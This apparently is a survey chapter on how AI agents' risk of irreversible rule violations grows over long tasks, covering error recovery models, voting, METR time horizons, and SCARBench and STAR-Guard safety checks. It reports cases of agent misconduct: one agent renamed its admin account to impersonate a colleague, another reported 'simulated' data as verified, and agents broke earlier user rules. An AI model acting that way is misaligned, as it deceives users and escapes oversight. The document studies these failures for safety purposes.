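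Even models with nothing in common can fail together if they rely on the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes reviewers who must approve a risky change to a computer system and who all read the same outdated measurements. Suppose the data are wrong 1% of the time, and each of three reviewers approves a dangerous change with probability 90% when the data are wrong and 0.1% when they are right. Suppose also that the reviewers' errors are independent apart from their shared reliance on the data. Each reviewer errs about 1% of the time overall, so an operator who assumes full independence expects all three to err together once in a million decisions, but the true rate is about one in 137. He and Yu show that adding reviewers without raising the number of approvals required never increases the number of separate faults needed to get a bad change through.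 Using separate sources of data can increase that number.

Using several models also has a drawback when agents work separately and a single violation is unacceptable, because it raises the chance that at least one agent is flawed. If a fleet runs one model with a 10% chance of a flaw, there is a 10% chance that every copy is flawed. If it runs ten models with independent 10% chances, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 65%, while the chance that all of them are falls to one in ten billion. An operator who fears a mass failure should spread the work over several models, but one who cannot accept even one violation should use the safest model for all the work and save the others for checking it.

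The failures in these studies were common enough to count, and the correlation may be different for rare ones. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. If two agents each commit a violation once in a million tasks and their failures are independent, both will commit one on the same task about once in a trillion tasks. An operator would need to run trillions of tasks to confirm that rate.

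## Errors that can be corrected before they do harm

Many of an agent's mistakes do no lasting harm because the agent, another program or a person corrects them in time. For example, a wrong figure in a draft does no harm until somebody acts on it. An *error* is a mistake that can still be corrected, whereas a *violation* is one that can't. An agent that takes one step per second and makes an error about every two minutes may still go a whole day without a violation.

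### Working, in error, violated

Suppose an agent is always in one of three states.

- If it is working, it makes an error with probability a at each step and otherwise continues to work.
- If it is in error, it recovers with probability r, commits a violation with probability f, and otherwise stays in error.
- If it has committed a violation, it stays in the violated state forever.

Let W be the mean number of steps to a violation for a working agent, and E the same for an agent in error. Then

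W = 1 + (1 − a)W + aE,

E = 1 + rW + (1 − r − f)E.

The first equation gives W = 1/a + E. Putting this into the second gives

W = (r + f)/(af) + 1/f.

With a = 1%, r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the agent makes its first error after 100 steps on average, but the mean time to a violation is about 91,100 steps. Each error leads to a violation with probability f/(r + f), or one in 901, so the agent recovers from about 900 errors on average before one does permanent harm. The table shows the effect of changing one of the three numbers at a time.

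| Change | Mean number of steps to a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 91,100 |
| The agent never recovers (r = 0) | 1,100 |
| It recovers less often (r = 10%) | 11,100 |
| It recovers almost at once (r = 99.9%) | 101,000 |
| Errors are ten times rarer (a = 0.1%) | 902,000 |
| Errors are ten times less dangerous (f = 0.01%) | 910,100 |

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use the same model in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, with a = 3% and f = 5%. Raising r from zero to 25% lifts the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%, but the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is still only about 1%. They conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate, which is a fair description of agents that rarely recover. Once an agent recovers from most errors within a step or two, however, faster recovery adds little, and the operator gains more by making errors rarer or less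 dangerous.

Recovery lowers the hazard but does not make it shrink over time. The hazard is zero while the agent is working and f while it is in error. For an operator who cannot tell which state the agent is in, the hazard is a weighted average of the two. In the main example, this average settles within a few steps at about one in 91,000 per step, for a half-life of about 63,000 steps. The violated state is the model's only bottom component (the only part the agent can never leave), so a violation is still certain eventually.

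At a fixed error rate, this changes only if f is zero or keeps falling. The agent spends about 1.1% of its steps in error, so its total hazard is about 1.1% of the sum of f over all steps. If f falls steadily, the agent can have a lasting chance of safety only if that sum is finite. Making f exactly zero means removing every route from an error to a violation, for example by letting the agent work only on copies of files, and even then some route may remain. Making errors steadily rarer would also work, provided the total hazard is finite.

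### Voting before acting

An agent can also avoid errors by producing several answers and taking a vote among them before it acts. This can prevent even mistakes that no one could undo.

Suppose each vote is independent and correct with probability p, there is only one wrong answer, and voting continues until one answer leads by k votes. The correct answer's lead then rises and falls like the reserve of backups in the earlier example. Let ρ = (1 − p)/p. The expected value of ρ^lead does not change from one vote to the next. It is 1 at the start, when the lead is zero. If w is the probability that the wrong answer wins, then

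(1 − w)ρ^k + wρ^(−k) = 1,

which gives

w = ρ^k/(1 + ρ^k).

Each additional vote in the required lead therefore divides the error rate by almost the same factor. For a model that is wrong 1% of the time, that factor is 99.

| Required lead | Chance that the wrong answer wins | Chance of a million correct steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01% | practically zero | 2.0 |
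| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.1 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the run's length, because one more vote is enough for a run 99 times as long. In an endless run, the lead has to keep growing. To stay within the earlier limit of δ/(k(k+1)) with a total budget of 1%, this model would need a lead of 8 votes at the millionth step and 11 at the billionth.

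All these figures assume independent votes, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Voting also works only if the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time at some step, more voting makes the error more likely. The wrong answer wins 77% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and 98% of the time when it needs a lead of ten.

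### A million steps without an error

The largest demonstration of this method is MAKER, a system that Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In the tests that prompted the experiment, leading language models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with a few more.

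MAKER gives every move to a fresh agent. The agent receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and answers with the next move and the resulting position. All the agents ran GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because such answers were more often wrong. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

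The theory fits this result well. The model's error rate was around one in 1,000, so if votes were independent, a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance of a perfect run, while a lead of two would give only a 35% chance. But this was only one run, and a much less reliable system could also have succeeded once.

The errors were not fully independent. If all steps had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues included very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones instead of discarding them. One step took 18 rounds of voting, which would practically never happen at an error rate of one in 1,000. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than the rest. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that one unlucky wording cannot cause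 errors in every vote.

The method was easier to apply to this puzzle than it would be to most agents' work. The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues call this *execution* and largely leave *insight*, the ability to find a strategy, to future work. Each agent could learn all it needed to know about the past from the position of the disks. Meyerson and colleagues also knew the correct answer to every step in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the required lead before the full run.

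The votes were also easy to count because each step had only one correct move, so correct answers matched exactly. Two good replies to a customer's complaint, however, will almost never match word for word. A second program could check whether they mean the same thing, but it would make errors too.

The work must also divide into very small steps. If an agent carries out m steps before each vote, all m must be right for its vote to count towards the correct answer. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, an agent with a 1% error rate that votes only after every 1,000 steps costs about 23,000 times as much to run as one that votes after each step, for the same required lead. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that majority voting only marginally increased the number of steps models could carry out in a single answer. The many steps before each vote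 may be one reason.

Agents can debate one another without needing matching answers, but the mathematics is less favourable. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) offers a theory of why it works to split up a task and cross-check each part, and treats MAKER as a loosely similar case. The theory does not cover general debate, because an agent's arguments can be persuasive but wrong.

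An operator could have several models vote on whether a proposed action is permitted. This is a yes-or-no question even when the task is open-ended, so for safety the models may not need to agree on which action to take. The vote's reliability depends on how well the models recognise dangerous actions.

### When one mistake leads to more

The three-state model assumes that an agent recovers at a constant rate, but a mistake may put the agent in a situation it has never met, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for programs that learn by copying an expert, such as one that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver. The recordings show how to stay in the middle of the road but may never show how to get back from the edge.

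Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. Over T steps it has T chances to make its first mistake, and after that it may do everything wrong until the end, which is at most T steps. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

T × ε × T = T²ε.

A program with an ε of one in 100,000 that never recovers from its first mistake makes an average of about 5 mistakes in 1,000 steps and about 480 in 10,000. A run ten times as long therefore has almost a hundred times as many mistakes.

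*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. Here ε is the program's error rate in the situations that the program itself meets, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant, so the bound grows only linearly with T. With a u of 3 and the same ε, the bound is 0.03 for 1,000 steps and 0.3 for 10,000.

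To lower the error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues let the program act while an expert records what the program should have done. They add these corrections to the training data, retrain the program and repeat. In their tests on two video games, this worked better than earlier methods. But this training cannot make u small if the mistake is permanent, since even a perfect expert cannot restore a deleted file that had no other copy.

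These results are about mistakes, but the risk of a violation follows the same pattern. In the three-state model without recovery, the chance that the agent is in error after t steps is at first about a·t. The average hazard therefore rises as a·f·t, and the total risk grows with the square of the run's length. With good recovery, the average hazard is constant and the total risk grows linearly.

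Errors can also grow faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces. It proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the physical system dampens disturbances by itself. The result applies to programs that learn only from demonstrations and respond smoothly and predictably to what they observe. Committing to several actions at a time or learning from demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can avoid the problem. For discrete actions, such as the tokens a language model writes, errors grow at most polynomially, and a suitable training objective can sometimes remove the effect of the number of steps.

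A language model's earlier mistakes can also lead it to make more. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, some of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Models were less accurate when the history contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. This probably happens because language models learn to continue text in the way it began, and text full of errors usually continues with more errors.

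Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, were less accurate when the history contained errors. Models trained to reason before answering avoided this effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one, and their written reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Because Sinha and colleagues chose the errors themselves, this is good evidence that errors in the history cause the drop in accuracy. However, the task is artificial, and its accuracy measure gives no credit for correcting an earlier mistake.

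Removing earlier turns from the context also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve it. Clearing an agent's history may also remove its safety rules, so the operator needs to restate them.

### Whether agents notice and repair their errors

Coding agents provide some early figures on repair. *SWE-agent* (2024) found at least one failed file edit in just over half of 2,294 runs of an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, an attempted edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but *SWE-agent* puts the chance at 57.2% after one failure, and it fell further with more failures. Some of this drop is probably due to selection rather than self-conditioning, because difficult edits are more likely to fail repeatedly.

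The model is also old, and recovery has probably improved since. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) finds that weaker models have more failed edits than stronger ones. Its worst case is an agent whose edits to the same file failed 183 times in a row, until it reached its cost limit.

An agent must notice an error before it can repair it. Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of them. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

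In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, and in 34 an agent responded, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the same false belief, so the problem returned in another form.

These figures do not give the recovery rate r, because the sample contains only runs that failed. A run in which the agents repaired every error would normally have succeeded, so it would not be in the sample. Even in the failed runs, Wang and colleagues found errors that the agents had repaired before a different error caused the failure. An AI model did the annotation, and no one has yet measured how well it agrees with human annotators.

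Experiments that deliberately put agents into a faulty state avoid this selection. Wang and colleagues cite the CUA-Recovery benchmark, which starts agents in 2,250 desktop states that already contain an error. The agents were aware of the error at most 44% of the time. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports that recovery rates fall sharply once the screenshot showing the original mistake is no longer in the agent's context, and that agents then mostly patch the symptoms.

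An agent can also appear to have recovered when it has not. For instance, it may finish tidying a folder after silently overwriting files the user wanted to keep. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) therefore tests a repair by replaying the remaining actions of a successful run from the repaired state and checking whether they still produce the right result.

### Effects that no rollback can undo

A common repair for an error is a *rollback*, which returns the agent to an earlier saved state. Wang and colleagues judge that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it after a rollback.

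Rolling back an agent also doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have undone either action. An administrator could change the account's name back, but the recipient had already received the message.

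*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions by whether someone can reverse them exactly, only compensate for them, recover from them only with difficulty, or not undo them at all. A refund compensates for a wrong charge but does not erase it. The paper argues that before letting an agent act alone, the operator needs not only an undo command but also a copy of the earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested procedure, and protection for any work done since. Tests of the classification revealed exceptions even among routine operations, including one in Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code.

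An irreversible action can take the agent from working to violated without passing through the error state, where mistakes can still be repaired. Suppose the agent in the main example also has a one-in-100,000 chance per step of sending confidential data to a stranger while it is working normally. Its mean time to a violation falls from about 91,000 steps to about 48,000. Even if it repaired every other error, the mean would rise only to about 101,000.

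Trying to recover from an error can also cause violations. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, it may pay again. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents on such faults, mainly with two small open models, and Wang and colleagues report that simply retrying duplicated the outside effect in 53% of its trials. A rollback creates the same danger, because the restored agent may have no record that it already paid. Ordinary software avoids double payments by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the bank can recognise a repeat. But an agent may word its second request differently and generate a new key, and the bank will treat it as a new payment. In another benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, putting a key on every request reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%.

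If 1% of recoveries in the three-state model cause a violation, the mean time to a violation falls from about 91,100 steps to about 9,100. Almost all the risk then comes from the recoveries themselves, so an agent that recovers eagerly but carelessly may be less safe than one that stops and asks for help.

Delaying an action's outside effect is often safer than trying to undo it. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Cordon, which holds an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any. Suppose every email waits ten steps and a checker has an independent 50% chance at each step of noticing a bad one. Only about 0.1% of bad emails would leave the outbox. But if the checker can never recognise 5% of the bad emails, about 5.1% would get out, and a longer delay would hardly help. Some actions, such as a trade at the current price or a fire warning,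 lose their value if they wait.

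## What measurements of AI agents show about risk over long runs

The hazards in the examples so far were mostly assumed. Researchers have measured AI agents' task failures far more thoroughly than their violations of safety rules, and the best-known data show how success falls as tasks get longer. These data cannot show whether an agent's hazard rises or falls during a task, because longer tasks also differ from shorter ones in other ways. The few direct measurements of violations show that an agent may break a rule it would have followed if the user had repeated it, while still completing the task almost as often as before.

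### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs for it. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it estimates the human time for each task in a large collection, most of them in software and machine learning. For each agent, METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. A horizon of 12 hours therefore means 12 hours of human work, however long the agent takes.

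In early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the collection has few tasks this long and METR often has to guess how long they would take a human. METR (2026) had already noted in January that its updated collection contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

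In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can check may therefore be little evidence of how well an agent will do when it has to judge whether an action is appropriate.

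### A constant hazard, then a falling one

Ord assumes that an agent has a constant hazard, or the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, because a long task is a chain of subtasks and the agent must get every one right. The agent's half-life is then its usual time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Its 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was 15 minutes, or 25%, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

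The constant-hazard model fitted humans less well. They succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. A constant hazard would then imply a success rate of 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but the human success rate was still above 20%.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, in which the hazard falls over time if κ is below one. Hamilton estimated κ to be below one for every model. This convinced Ord, who revised the earlier view in February and gives a typical κ of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

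| Human time for the task | Success, constant hazard | Success, Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 minutes | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| 72 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 120 hours | 0.1% | 6% |

The Weibull curve predicts higher success rates than a constant hazard does on very long tasks, and lower rates on short ones. With a constant hazard, this agent is predicted to succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to ten minutes, compared with only up to 37 seconds with the Weibull curve.

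METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain. An operator worried about rare violations would need horizons at reliability far above 99%, where the choice of curve matters even more.

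### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and this alone can make the hazard appear to fall, just as differences in frailty among agents do. Even if the hazard within each task is constant, easy tasks make up a larger share of an agent's successes as tasks get longer.

Ord warned of this effect in a footnote in 2025. Let k describe the hazard within each task in the same way that κ describes the curve across tasks. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that any k at least as large as κ can produce exactly the same curve if difficulty varies between tasks in the right way. A κ of 0.6 is therefore consistent with a falling hazard (k = 0.6), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2). Testing more tasks once each would not show which is correct, because all three produce identical results.

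Zhao also simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty. A Weibull fit to the results gave a κ of 0.53, an even steeper apparent fall in hazard than in METR's data.

Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily outside that range. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The hazard per minute of human time will also look close to zero between 2 and 30 minutes, simply because those tasks are about equally hard for the models.

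### What a second run adds

Running the same task more than once helps show whether an agent fails by chance or because some tasks are beyond it. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all four-hour tasks. If every run has an independent 50% chance of success, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs succeed 50% of the time. METR's data show more agreement between runs than independence would produce, as in the second case. All of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

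Zhao uses this agreement to estimate how the hazard changes. If the hazard within each task is constant, two runs of a four-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult eight-hour task. Two runs of a four-hour task should therefore both succeed as often as a single run of an eight-hour task, however much difficulty varies. If the hazard rises during a task, the eight-hour run is riskier than the two four-hour runs, because it includes the dangerous later hours. The single task that matches the pair is then shorter than eight hours. If the hazard falls, the matching task is longer than eight hours. For a Weibull hazard, it is

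2^(1/k)

times as long as the task in the pair.

For the strongest models in METR's newer data, the matching task is about 1.4 times as long by the median estimate, which gives a k of about 1.9. Taken at face value, this means the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of the earlier conclusion. In the main analysis, the confidence intervals for nine of the ten models lie entirely in the range that indicates a rising hazard. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, is consistent with this. In that analysis, a task must be 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the usual horizon for there to be a 50% chance that four runs all succeed. With a constant hazard, it would have to be four times shorter.

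The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile, however. When Zhao uses only tasks for which METR measured the human time, none of the ten intervals lies entirely in the range that indicates a rising hazard. Runs launched together may also have similar results for reasons other than task difficulty, such as a shared server fault, which would make the hazard appear to rise. Depending on the model, a correlation between runs of 0.26 to 0.65 beyond what difficulty explains would be enough to change the estimate to a constant hazard. Zhao finds no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in the main analyses, and this result is more secure.

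### The same steps in a longer task

All these estimates also rely on what Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*, that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard for the agent as a one-hour task. METR's data record only whether a run completed the task, so they can hardly be used to test this assumption. If success falls with task length, a model in which the assumption holds can usually reproduce the data exactly, even if the assumption is false.

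Zhao therefore built tasks that begin with the same steps at every length. The model receives a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies its last result by the next number in the first list and adds the next number in the second. A 24-step task is the first 24 steps of a 48-step task. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted each of 100 such tasks eight times at each length.

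When the tasks had 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs (87%) got every step right. When they had 48 steps, 573 of 800 (72%) got the first 24 right. Success was lower in the longer version for 65 of the 100 tasks, higher for 17 and the same for 18. In later experiments with new tasks, the same model's success fell by 9.5 to 14 percentage points. Zhao also compared 48 steps with 96 for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and its success on the first 48 fell by 31.5 points.

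In one of the Qwen experiments, lengthening the task from 24 steps to 48 raised the failure rate most near the end of the first 24 steps. On steps 19 to 24, the rate was 1.8% in the shorter task and 13.4% in the longer one. The hazard at a given step therefore depended on how much work the prompt contained as well as on what the model had done so far.

For Qwen3-8B, most of this effect came from the longer lists. When the model received lists of 48 numbers but had to return only the first 24 results, its success rate was 11.5 points lower than with lists of 24, even though the longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more results made little further difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the drop, and asking for more results also lowered its success rate.

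Zhao measured directly whether the hazard rose within a single run. If the two halves of a 48-step task were equally risky, the chance of getting the whole task right would be the square of the chance of getting the first half right. In the pilot, the success rate on the whole task was about 50 percentage points below that figure, averaged over the tasks, so at least some tasks became riskier in their second half. This result does not depend on the prefix assumption, but it does assume that runs are independent.

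When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate returned to the level of a short task. In practice, someone would have to check the intermediate result before restarting, because an agent that starts from a wrong number will carry the error forward.

The experiments used two open models on one artificial task, with no tools or outside environment, so they do not establish how the hazard changes for an agent that edits files or sends emails. But they show that success on short tasks can overstate how reliably a model will carry out the same steps in a long task.

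### Ten models on short and long tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, studied tasks closer to everyday agent work. They tested ten open-weight models in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted the tasks into four groups by the estimated time a person would need. The table gives success rates for the standard set-up, without added memory.

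| Human time for the task | Mean of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 75.8% | 53.5% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 47.5% | 12.1% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 84.8% | 22.2% | 12.1% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 79.8% | 34.3% | 8.1% |

All ten models did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but the size of the decline depended on the type of work. On a partial-credit score, software engineering fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues found that a document task that takes a human 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. Tasks that take a human the same time can therefore involve very different numbers of steps at which an agent can fail.

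They also conclude that success falls faster than a constant hazard would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If tasks of 30 to 120 minutes were four times as long as those, a constant hazard would predict a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo, they assume that tasks in the second group are twice as long as those in the first. A constant hazard would then predict a success rate of 28.6%, but the model succeeded on 12.1%.

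These length ratios are too low if length means human time. The shortest task in the 30-to-120-minute group takes at least six times as long as any task in the shortest group. With a ratio of six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B falls to 19%, below what the model achieved, and with a more typical ratio of 20 it falls to 0.4%. For Mistral Nemo, the conclusion reverses once the ratio exceeds about 3.4. The ratios of two and four might be right if length means the number of steps, but Khanal and colleagues do not establish this. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so Zhao's objection applies whichever ratio is correct.

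GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing even the first subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% of runs on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that one error leads to others. The increases could also occur because long tasks are harder from the start, which would violate the prefix assumption. Either way, an operator cannot safely estimate the risk of a long job by treating it as a series of short ones.

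### Rules from earlier in the conversation

A failed task in these studies usually meant a wrong or missing result. To measure broken safety rules, Shen and colleagues built SCARBench, which has 103 scenarios involving files, email, money, calendars and devices, network requests, and scripts. In one of them, the user asks the agent to delete a data file but make a backup first. The conversation then moves on to Kyoto's literature, the history of Japanese writing and Bauhaus architecture. After 84 messages, the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file. A program then checks whether the agent deleted the file and whether it made the backup first.

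Every scenario has four versions. The conversation before the final request is either short or long (about 6,000 tokens), and the final request either repeats the rule or leaves it out. The task, the tools and the rule are the same in all four, and no one tries to trick the agent, so any difference between versions must come from the length of the conversation or the missing reminder.

The strictest measure compares the two long versions by counting the cases in which the agent completes the task safely with a reminder but unsafely without one. Seven models ran every scenario five times, which gives 515 pairs per model. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 11.5%.

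| Model | Unsafe completions, short, no reminder | Unsafe completions, long, reminder | Unsafe completions, long, no reminder | Safe with reminder, unsafe without (long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
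| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 8.5% |

GPT-5.5 did measurably worse only when the conversation was long and the user did not repeat the rule. Llama-3.1-8B is a special case because it made no meaningful progress in half of its long runs without a reminder. Its 8.5% reflects how rarely it completed a task safely even with the reminder, more than any skill at remembering rules.

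At a 12.4% risk per job, GPT-5.5 would have about an even chance of breaking a rule within five jobs if every job brought a new scenario of this kind. But the failures probably cluster in certain scenarios. The confidence interval for the 11.5% runs from 6.4% to 17.1%, almost twice as wide as it would be if all 515 pairs were independent. An agent that repeats the same job could therefore last much longer than five jobs or fail almost at once, depending on how well it handles that job.

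Every SCARBench scenario contains a rule that the agent can break, but most real tasks may not, so these figures do not give the hazard for ordinary use. SCARBench also counts a run as unsafe if the agent breaks the required procedure and then repairs the result, so some of the failures may be correctable errors instead of violations. On the other hand, 6,000 tokens is a short history for an agent that works for days, and the tests include no attackers.

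### Restoring the rule and checking the action

Shen and colleagues propose a two-layer remedy called STAR-Guard. In the first layer, a language model reads every user message as it arrives and looks for safety rules that should remain in force. It stores what each rule covers, which action triggers it and what it requires. When a later request matches a stored rule, the system adds the rule to the request, so the agent gets the reminder that the user left out.

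The second layer is an ordinary program that checks each action before it takes effect. If the agent tries to delete the data file without a backup, the program makes one, confirms that it succeeded, and only then allows the deletion. If the rule prohibits the action outright, the program blocks it.

With both layers, the rate of unsafe completions in the hardest version fell from 12.4% to zero for GPT-5.5. It also fell to zero for GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, to 0.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to 1.2% for Qwen-3.6, to 1.9% for Qwen3.5-4B and to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of tasks completed safely rose for every model, including from 76.3% to 94.0% for GPT-5.5, so the system was not merely blocking actions.

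Shen and colleagues tested each layer separately on Qwen3.5-4B, whose rate of unsafe completions without protection was 31.1%. Reminders alone reduced it to 4.3%, and checks alone to 2.1%. A general instruction to follow all earlier requirements reduced it only to 28.0%, and replacing the conversation with a summary raised it to 35.3%, presumably because the summary sometimes dropped the rule. Storing information helps only if the right part of it reaches the agent when it is needed, and in Khanal and colleagues' tests, giving agents a notepad never improved their scores on long tasks.

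STAR-Guard guarantees that an action can take effect only if it satisfies all the active rules, but a rule protects the user only if the language model noticed it, recorded it correctly and activated it at the right time. Both layers rely on the same stored rule, so they fail together if the model misses it. This may explain the remaining failures of Qwen3.5-4B. In each of the five repetitions, exactly two of the 103 scenarios ended unsafely. If they were the same two each time, the cause is a fixed gap in the system, and the agent will fail whenever it meets those situations.

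The tests also cover only one kind of rule, which requires one action to come before another. STAR-Guard can handle prohibitions too, but the 103 scenarios contain none. A rule such as "don't send anything the client might find offensive" would be harder to handle, because no simple check of tool calls can decide whether an email complies. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the hazard is zero. An agent with a one-in-500 chance of failure per run would have a 36% chance of completing 515 independent runs without a failure.

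### What task failures reveal about violations

Rates of task failure and violation can move independently. In short conversations with no reminder, GLM-5.2 failed to complete 13% of the tasks but completed none unsafely. In long conversations, GPT-5.5 completed 89.7% of tasks with a reminder and 88.7% without one, counting both safe and unsafe completions, but unsafe completions rose from 1.0% with the reminder to 12.4% without it. A benchmark that checked only whether the agent finished would have recorded only the drop of one percentage point in completions.

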